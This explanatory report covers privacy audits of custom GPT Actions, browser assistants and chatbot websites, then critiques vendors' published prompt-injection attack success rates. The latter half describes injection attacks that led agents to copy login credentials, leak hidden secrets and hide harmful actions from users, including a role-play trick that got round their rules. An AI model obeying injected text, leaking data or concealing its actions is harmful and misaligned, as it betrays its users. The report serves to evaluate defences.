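Testers have to search for more than plain text, because many websites send a hash of an e-mail address, a string of characters calculated from it. The same address always gives the same hash, so an advertising company that receives the same hash from two websites can tell that they share a customer. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, therefore also searched for hashed, encoded and compressed versions of their test identity. Testers also have to find out who owns each web address that receives data, because ChatGPT's website sends data to other addresses that belong to OpenAI, and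 counting these as outsiders would exaggerate the sharing.

### What custom GPTs ask for

The largest comparisons of policy and behaviour concern custom GPTs, which can send information to outside services through components that OpenAI calls Actions. The developer of an Action specifies the data the Action needs, such as "email address of the user", and links to a privacy policy. ChatGPT then picks out matching details from the conversation and sends them to the service.

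Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) read these specifications instead of recording traffic for *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (first titled *Data Exposure from LLM Apps*). This method let them cover thousands of services, but it shows only the data an Action requests, which may differ from the data it receives.

OpenAI had no complete list of GPTs, so in May 2024 the researchers gathered links from 13 directories, including OpenAI's own store, and downloaded the descriptions of about 119,000 GPTs. Only 4.6% of these GPTs had Actions, and the researchers found 4,592 different Actions.

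Developers described the same data in many ways and several languages. Three people sorted 1,000 descriptions into types, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then sorted all 40,000. For each one, it was given the five most similar human-sorted examples. About a third fitted no existing type, so the researchers added new types until they had 145, which left 8% unsorted. Reviewers checked 2,013 further descriptions and found that GPT-4o had chosen the right type for 91.5%.

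Half of the Actions asked for at least five kinds of data. Among GPTs with Actions, 9.1% included one that asked for passwords, access keys or similar credentials, a request OpenAI prohibits. One recipe GPT had two Actions. The recipe search Action received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, and the advertising Action received the whole question, including details about the user's health.

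### How well the policies covered it

To check these requests against the privacy policies, GPT-4o first picked out the sentences about data collection. It then compared every requested item with each of those sentences and chose one of five labels.

| Label | What the policy contains | What the Action asks for | Counts as disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A statement that the company collects the time of each request | A time | Yes |
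| Vague | A reference to any data the user posts through the service | A script | Yes |
| Omitted | A statement that the company collects only names and postal addresses | An e-mail address | No |
| Ambiguous | A denial that the company collects personal data, and a description of how it uses personal data | A shopping category | No |
| Incorrect | A denial that the company collects personal information | The user's level of fitness | No |

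Only 5.8% of Actions had a privacy policy that covered all the data they requested. This count includes vague disclosures, although the abstract describes these Actions as "clearly disclosing" their practices. One Action was counted with 20 vague disclosures and no clear ones. Nearly half of the Actions disclosed more than half of the data they collected.

The 5.8% figure is probably too low. Two reviewers checked the labels for 625 items and found 87.4% correct, but most of the errors counted against the developers. The method caught 98.8% of the real gaps in the policies, but 13.4% of the gaps it reported weren't real. These rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 73 of roughly 150 properly disclosed items, though this estimate is approximate because the published rates are averages. One false flag was enough to exclude an Action from the 5.8%, so the figure may leave out many honest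 developers.

Many policies were useless for any method of checking. Among those that appeared at least four times, 27% were empty, one third belonged to another company, such as Google or GitHub, and 3.8% contained only an invisible image used to track visitors.

Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, looked only at personal data. Of 5,286 GPTs, they rated the policies of 15% as complete, 43% as partial and 38% as broken, and excluded the rest. The 15% figure is probably too high, because their breakdown by type of data suggests that about 750 of the 792 GPTs with complete policies asked for no personal data and so had nothing to disclose. Of the 398 GPTs that asked for an e-mail address, 13 had a complete policy.

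Carrillo and colleagues also ran three small services of their own to see what data ChatGPT sent them. One developer's specification had asked for the user's original words with names and other sensitive details replaced by asterisks. The researchers found that GPTs send the full text without redacting it. An Action can therefore receive more than its developer wanted, and reading the specification alone would not reveal this.

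### What browser assistants sent

A browser assistant is a small program, called an extension, that adds a chatbot alongside every page the user opens. It can read whatever the user can read, including pages behind a login. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) recorded the traffic of ten assistants for Google Chrome: Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, Harpa, Wiseone, TinaMind and Copilot: AI Assistant, which is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The published version leaves out Wiseone and covers the other nine, according to UC Davis' *Big Help or Big Brother?*. The results below come from the earlier version.

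The researchers visited 20 websites with each assistant. Ten were public, such as news sites and shops, and the others held private or sensitive material, including a health portal, a bank, a tax authority and a dating service. On each site they asked the assistant to summarise the page and then answer a question about it. They logged in to the private sites with their own accounts, which made the pages realistic but also sent their own records to the vendors. They could have avoided this by using invented data.

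| Assistant | Data sent to its own servers | Data sent to other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Harpa | The full page on all 20 sites | Page addresses, to the analytics company Mixpanel |
| Merlin | Page contents and text typed into forms, including a US Social Security number | The user's questions and identifiers, to Google Analytics |
| MaxAI | Page contents | Page addresses, to Mixpanel |
| Sider | Page contents | User and chat identifiers, to Google Analytics |
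| TinaMind | Incomplete page contents | User and chat identifiers, to Google |
| Perplexity | Questions and page addresses | None reported |

An assistant needs some access to a page to summarise it, so sending the text to the vendor's servers is often part of the service. Summarising the page doesn't require sending the user's question to Google Analytics. The researchers also found no sign that the assistants monitored ordinary scrolling and clicking when not in use, although two responded automatically to Google searches.

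Perplexity sent only the page's address and had its own server fetch the page. The server wasn't logged in as the user, so it couldn't access private pages. Wiseone asked for consent on each new site.

Harpa's page in Google's extension store stated "we do not collect or sell user data". Its traffic contradicted the claim about collecting, and so did the same page, where Harpa declared that it handled personal information, browsing history and website content. Perplexity came out as the most private of the ten assistants, but its listing declared no data collection, which was hard to reconcile with its extension sending page addresses to the company.

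A Harpa spokesperson in effect told Claburn, a reporter for The Register, that users should expect a cloud service to receive their data, and that anyone who objects can connect the extension to a model on their own computer. This reasonably explains why the data leaves the user's computer, but it doesn't justify a statement that Harpa collects none.

Vekaria and colleagues also concluded that collecting health records violated HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. The traffic alone doesn't establish a violation, because HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and companies working for them, and usually doesn't cover an extension that a patient chooses to install.

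### The test for profiling

The researchers next tested whether the assistants built a profile of the user. They invented a rich man from Southern California, born in the 1980s, who liked equestrian sports. Depending on the run, they revealed these details through searches, by browsing suitable pages or by having the assistant summarise those pages. They then asked questions such as "Am I rich?" and allowed only yes-or-no answers. In the control condition, they asked the same questions without first revealing the details. They ran every test three times and used the majority answer.

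After the searches, ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider recognised all five attributes and used them in a new browser tab. TinaMind and Perplexity showed little or no sign of profiling.

Ordinary browsing produced much weaker evidence. Monica and Sider answered yes to the questions about age and horses after browsing, but they had given the same answers in the control condition. Copilot's result is more convincing because Copilot answered no to every question in the control condition and yes to the questions about location and horses after summarising the pages.

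The correct answer to every question was yes, so an assistant that tends to agree with the user would appear to have a profile. Adding a few questions whose correct answer was no, such as "Do I live in Alaska?", would have revealed this tendency. The new tab also belonged to the same browser session, so the test can't show that a profile lasts until the next day. Harpa and Copilot did save the whole chat history in browser storage that can survive closing the browser, and sent it with new questions.

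BGR's *AI Web Browsers Are Spying On You* notes that the study predates browsers with a built-in assistant, such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. The same test would work on these browsers.

### Chatbot websites in 2026

More recent audits applied the method to chatbots' own websites. Jazlan and colleagues sent the prompt "pregnancy test near me" to 20 chatbots and found that 17 shared information with at least one other company. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable parts of the conversation, including the chatbot's reply, to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what appears on visitors' screens for the website's owner to replay. All three vendors named some recipients in their privacy policies but left out Clarity. A partial list probably misleads readers more than no list would, because it looks complete.

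Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 chatbots in May 2026, including some for health, legal and educational questions. They found that 21 sent conversation titles to tracking companies and nine sent the user's exact words. Some health chatbots passed on a message about anxiety and poor sleep.

The cause was often an ordinary analytics tool, which reports the title of each page a visitor opens. A title like "Men's Running Shoes" reveals little, but a chatbot generates a title from the user's question, so the tool reports what the user asked about.

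Because the chatbot writes the title after its first answer, a test with a single prompt can miss the leak. Of the nine general-purpose chatbots the researchers examined more closely, six leaked something when the user submitted a prompt, and all nine did when the user returned to an earlier conversation. Jazlan and colleagues had used only one prompt per session, so they may have missed some of this sharing.

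The titles weren't always anonymous. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, eight sent the user's e-mail address, sometimes as a hash, to a company that also received the conversation data. Bekos and colleagues accepted all cookies and used free accounts from one location in the US, so users elsewhere or with stricter settings may have less of their data shared.

Several vendors' policies said they didn't sell or share data for targeted advertising, but advertising companies' tools on their websites collected conversation data. The researchers suggest the vendors may not have realised what those tools capture. That is plausible, since one of them, TheLawGPT, fixed its settings after the researchers reported the problem. Six others acknowledged the report or forwarded it internally. OpenAI and xAI had already removed the trackers that collected such data from ChatGPT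 and Grok.

The audits' findings conflict on private chats, which vendors offer for conversations users don't want saved. Jazlan and colleagues found that no private chat they tested sent conversation content or the user's identity to other companies. According to LeakyLM, a 2026 report from the research institute IMDEA Networks on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity, exposure occurred whether or not users chose a private mode. The report doesn't include separate measurements for private mode, so Jazlan and colleagues' result is the better evidence, at least for their test conditions.

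### What happens after the data arrives

The tester's recording ends when the data reaches the recipient's server. If a vendor then forwards the data to an advertiser from that server, the transfer doesn't pass through the user's browser, so neither the tester's proxy nor an ad blocker will detect it.

LeakyLM found indirect evidence of such forwarding in a configuration file that Claude's website loads. The file listed eleven outside services, including those of Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn, for which Anthropic had set up forwarding from its own servers. The forwarding applied only to users who accepted non-essential cookies. The file is good evidence that the forwarding was set up, but it is weaker evidence of what each service received, because the researchers couldn't observe the transfers.

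Recorded traffic also can't show how long a recipient keeps the data or what it does with it. Anna Maria Mandalari, the browser assistant study's senior author, said in a news release quoted by Euronews (2025) that users can't know what happens to their data after collection. A policy that promises not to use conversations for targeted advertising could be true even if an advertising company received them.

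Deletion is just as hard to verify. Vekaria and colleagues deleted their chat histories between experiments but acknowledged that the vendors' servers might have kept them. A tester can tell an assistant an invented fact, delete the conversation and ask about the fact a month later. The deletion failed if the assistant repeats the fact, but even if it doesn't, the vendor may still have the conversation in a backup or a log that the assistant can't read.

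Some policies set no limit to test against. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of chatbot developers' privacy policies, warns of the risks of keeping chats indefinitely. If a policy allows indefinite retention, finding an old chat on the vendor's server wouldn't contradict it, whatever the chat's age.

Vague wording also makes sharing hard to challenge. The LeakyLM researchers criticise phrases such as "business partners", which could include almost any recipient. Wu and colleagues' scoring favours vague wording, because a policy that mentions "any data you provide" passes for every item, while one that lists nine items fails if the Action requests a tenth. Counting vague and clear disclosures separately would prevent the less informative policy from scoring better.

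Privacy policies also change often, so testers need dated copies of them as much as they need dated copies of product documentation. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found 3,463 edited sentences between successive versions of the policies it covered.

### Regulators and false claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the agency warned companies selling access to language models that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The warning covered promises in advertising and terms of service, and deception by omission. A policy that names some recipients but leaves out the one receiving whole conversations might therefore be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true.

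The FTC's case against the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas is the closest to the audits described here. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*, the case concerned false promises about sharing users' data with outsiders, and an AI company received the data. The settlement order prohibits future misrepresentations about data practices.

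In May 2026 the FTC proposed orders against CMG and two other companies over "Active Listening", a service that supposedly used AI to target advertising based on what people said near their devices. The FTC alleged the service didn't exist. Unusually for a privacy case, the companies had claimed to collect far more data than they did. Recorded traffic from a phone could have cast doubt on that claim. LexBlog reports that the companies had also claimed consumers opted in when they accepted the terms of their apps and devices. The proposed orders ban false statements about voice data and consent, according to DLA Piper (2026).

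The FTC also lists a settlement with Evolv Technologies over allegedly false claims about its AI security scanners. All three cases involved statements specific enough to disprove, but none concerned a chatbot's privacy policy.

The chatbot audits have started to reach regulators and courts. The LeakyLM researchers sent their findings to data protection authorities. They also reported the Grok findings to xAI, which hadn't replied by the time they published. Users have filed class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity over trackers. Perplexity stopped using Meta's tracker on 3 April 2026, three days after one of these suits was filed, though the researchers can only infer that the suit was the reason.

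## Published attack success rates: vendors' figures and outside tests

Microsoft says on its security page that Copilot blocks injected instructions but doesn't say how often. Anthropic and OpenAI publish rates for their models in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test scenarios in which an attack reaches its goal.

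An attack success rate is easier to check than a claim to "block" attacks, but only if readers know what the vendor counted. A rate of 1% could mean that one attempt in a hundred worked, or that attacks succeeded in one scenario in a hundred when attackers had 200 attempts at each, which would be a far better result for the vendor. The rate also depends on what the attacker knew, which safeguards were on, and whether success meant stolen data or just a strange answer.

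### Anthropic's rates

A browser agent opens pages, clicks and types for its user, so it constantly reads text written by strangers. In August 2025, Anthropic reported test results for Claude for Chrome, a browser extension then in a pilot (quoted in Willison, 2025). Injected instructions succeeded in 23.6% of 123 test cases when the agent worked autonomously without added protection.

Later that year Anthropic tested an improved version, with and without safeguards, against an in-house program that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives the resulting success rate as 1% and describes this as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem.

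The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against browser agents using Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, across 129 scenarios. Claude has almost certainly become harder to attack, but the three results can't be read as a trend because the 23.6% came from testing an unprotected agent on a set of test cases, while the 1% came from testing with an adaptive attacker. To interpret the Opus 5 result, a customer would also need to know how many attempts the attacker had at each scenario.

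The sample of 129 scenarios is also fairly small. Even if Anthropic had drawn them at random from all the situations a browser agent might encounter, the result would be consistent with up to 2.3% of those situations being vulnerable.

In a general injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The Decoder summarises Anthropic's position as a claim of near immunity "in its own software". A company that builds its own product on the model may not get the same safeguards.

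For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026) reports attack success rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, against an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% is probably a rate per attempt, because a test that counted whole scenarios would need at least about 240 of them to produce a figure that small. At 0.41% per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

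These figures are for older models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a newer Anthropic card, from November 2026, that includes a section on prompt injection.

### OpenAI's rates

OpenAI reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail, so readers need to subtract its figures from 100% before comparing them with Anthropic's. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection in October 2026. If both scores are simple shares of attacks, about one direct attack in 10,000 and one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. The indirect score matters far more to a company whose agent reads mail from outsiders.

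OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but did worse when attacks came through tools and outside content. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the model's robustness score was a perfect 1.000 for connectors, which link it to outside services, but 0.910 for function calls, which let it operate other software.

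The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training its production models, and credits it with making GPT-5.6 Sol the company's most robust model at the time.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red, the same attacker it later used to test the model. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes the 0.05% figure weaker evidence of how well GPT-5.6 Sol resists people who attack in ways GPT-Red doesn't, even if every attack in the test was new.

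| Model and task | Attack success rate | Reported conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, browser agent | 0% | 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% | 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 0.41% | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injection | About 0.05% | Attacks generated by GPT-Red |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, function calls | 9%, if the score is a share of attacks | Robustness score of 0.910 |
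| GPT-6 Sol, direct injection | 0.01% | Robustness score of 99.99% |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect injection | 2.87% | Robustness score of 97.13% |

This table does not support ranking the two companies, because the 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol come from different attacks on different targets. The figures also don't cover either company's newest model; OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

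### From one attempt to two hundred

In Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attack success rates depended heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The 17.8% is a rate per attempt, and the 78.6% is best read as the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts worked. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the expected share after ten attempts would be:

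1 − (1 − 0.178)^10 = 86%

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, attackers would succeed at least once in practically 100% of scenarios within 200 attempts. The measured share was much lower, probably because the scenarios differed. Attacks succeeded often in some scenarios, which raised the average success rate per attempt, but all 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of them.

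The calculation fails in the other direction too. Someone who knew only the 78.6% and assumed equal scenarios would estimate the rate per attempt as:

1 − (1 − 0.786)^(1/200) = 0.77%

That is 23 times too low. A vendor therefore has to publish both figures, because customers can't work out one from the other.

Anthropic may have used only 14 scenarios, since 11 out of 14 is 78.6% and eight out of 14 is 57.1%, though some larger numbers also fit. If it used 14, attacks succeeded in three fewer scenarios with the safeguards, and one more or one fewer success would change the rate by about seven percentage points.

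Whether an attacker gets 200 attempts depends on the product. Someone attacking an e-mail assistant can send many messages to many employees, but usually learns only whether data arrived. However, they can first practise on their own account, where they see every response.

Success rates measure how often attacks work when they are present, but most pages don't contain one. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. They also cite a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. An agent that reads random pages will rarely encounter an attack, but that rarity does little to protect a company that an attacker has chosen to target.

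### The government evaluation and the public competitions

In January 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles tasks such as e-mail, travel bookings and bank payments. AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack succeeded 11% of the time. Experts from the institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time.

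The model was the same in both cases, so the 11% rate was low mostly because the attacks were old. The institute also repeated its attacks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. As with Opus 4.6, the rate would have been close to 100% if the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally vulnerable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but the institute's method is still a good example to follow when testing newer agents.

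Public competitions bring in many more attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in spring 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios. An attempt succeeded if the agent broke one of its stated policies, for example by disclosing private data or making a forbidden payment.

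Although only about 3% of attempts succeeded, more than 60,000 in total, nearly all the agents broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts. The 3% rate includes attempts by beginners and by people trying out hopeless ideas, so it depends on the participants as well as the agents.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a later competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user in its answer. This stricter definition of success is realistic for data theft, since the victims of EchoLeak would also have seen little sign of the attack. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

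### How much of the attack range a test covers

Testing with a fixed list of old attacks understates the risk because vendors can read the list and train their models to resist everything on it. A real attacker will try something else, and defences generally weaken against attackers who adapt.

Nobody can test every possible attack. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 sequences of 50 tokens. Most of these are gibberish, so they instead looked for the basic ways injected text gets a model to obey. Their survey, PIAtlas, lists six: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a check can recognise it, the reason given for complying, the situation described and the form of response requested.

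They then combined 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack texts and sorted several thousand of them by these mechanisms. A language model labelled the texts and people checked the labels. Most attacks combined several techniques but drew them from only a few of the six mechanisms. Widely used tests for agents covered only some of the mechanisms. In LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack an e-mail assistant, people who could adapt their attacks favoured the mechanisms that those tests cover poorly.

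A test with 10,000 attacks may cover less than one with 500 if most of the 10,000 are variations on one idea. Limited variety is also a weakness of automated attackers that revise earlier attempts. Damianakis and Psounis expect that a search that makes small changes to known attacks will rarely find a different kind.

PIAtlas is a limited measure of coverage. Damianakis and Psounis present their six mechanisms as a hypothesis that a new attack could disprove, and they used only openly licensed datasets. The survey also classifies attacks by how they are written, not by how they arrive or what they are for. A vendor could therefore test all six mechanisms in web pages and still not know how its application handles attacks in attachments or stored memory.

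A test can also be too short. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three invented secrets into the hidden instructions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters turned off. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round and adjusted them to the chatbot's responses. After 25 rounds, or 250 attempts, the five defences that relied on a language model had leaked a little, but none had failed completely.

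When the researchers let the attacker continue, all five suffered critical leaks, the earliest in round 39 and the last in round 277. Leaks stayed minor for a long time and then became critical within a single round, so nobody could have predicted the failures by extending the trend from the first 250 attempts.

A low average rate can also hide one attack that works almost every time. If a product always fails against one of the 100 kinds of attack in a test and blocks the rest, the rate is 1%, but an attacker who knows the one that works will succeed every time. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes such an attack from June 2026. The security company LayerX persuaded browser agents that they were playing a game in which the usual rules didn't apply. All six products it tried, including OpenAI's Atlas and Anthropic's Claude extension, then copied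 a user's login credentials and sent them to the researchers.

LayerX used a harmless file for the demonstration. It says OpenAI fixed the problem and Anthropic's attempted fix failed. Six successes out of six don't contradict a published rate near zero, because the vendor's test may not have included this approach.

### How the definition of success changes the result

Deep and colleagues scored each response from 0 to 1. A leaked secret added 0.3, the chatbot's name added 0.1, and a copied phrase from its instructions added 0.05. Any score above zero counted as a leak.

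One configuration, which combined all the defences except a filter on the chatbot's output, leaked in 23 of 5,000 attempts. No attempt scored above 0.1, and a single secret would have added 0.3, so no secret got out. The attack success rate was therefore 0.5% if any leak counts, but zero if only secrets do. According to the paper's abstract, every defence relying on the model "eventually broke", which is true of this configuration only if leaking a harmless fragment counts as a break.

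The output filter, which blocked any response containing text from the hidden instructions, did best. The researchers recorded no leaks with it in 15,000 attempts. They describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the total for each of the two configurations they tested. Taken at face value, no leaks in 15,000 attempts implies a leak rate below 0.02%.

However, the scoring program searched for much the same text as the filter, so a secret that was output in altered form could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The experiment is good evidence that such a filter stops literal copies, but weak evidence about anything else. The secrets must also be known in advance, so the filter is better suited to a chatbot with a password in its instructions than to an e-mail assistant, which is supposed to repeat what is in the user's mail.

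Deep and colleagues also tested three models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. All three leaked every secret, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro within 10 rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 within 300. By that measure Claude was by far the most resistant, but its overall leak rate was 23%, slightly above Gemini's 20%. Each model also generated the attacks against itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because its attacks were less effective.

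### Vendors and outsiders as testers

Vendors can run tests that outsiders can't. Anthropic could test Opus 4.6 with its safeguards on and off, which is the only direct way to measure what the safeguards contribute. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, far more than most independent testers have. Vendors also don't risk breaking their own terms of service.

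But a vendor chooses the scenarios, the attacker and the figures that go into the summary. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, report in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the Mythos 5 model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. They acknowledge that Anthropic disclosed this in the June 2026 card, but complain that it did so quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They also found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable declines.

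Yet Mythos 5 did well on Gray Swan's test, where The Decoder reports that attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.6%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Both findings can be true, since a model may improve on one kind of task and get worse on another. With so many rates to choose from, a vendor can nearly always find a good one to put first. The most useful rate for customers is the one that matches their own use, even if it appears late in the vendor's report.

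Outside testers have the opposite incentive to vendors, as did the security companies that attacked Copilot. Deep and most of the other researchers on that study work for Swept AI, and their paper recommends keeping sensitive AI systems away from outside users until "tools like Swept AI" have verified the defences. The experiment may still be sound, but the recommendation also promotes their employer's product.

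PromptArmor, which found the Rovo bypass, now runs its own test, *FrontierBreach*. The test gives models long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and checks whether attackers can steal data or manipulate systems. PromptArmor bases the attacks on ones it has found in real products. It advertises the attacks' high success rates as a strength of the test, and says no other known test has recorded a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

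If that is right, Gemini 4 Carbon could have had a published rate of zero on every earlier test and still been vulnerable. But PromptArmor built its test to produce successful attacks, so its rates don't estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

Outsiders' most important advantage is that they can test the product customers buy. System cards mostly give attack success rates for a model, which don't cover the links, images and trusted servers behind many of Copilot's flaws. Testing the finished product covers all of these, but outsiders usually make too few attempts to produce a useful estimate of the risk.
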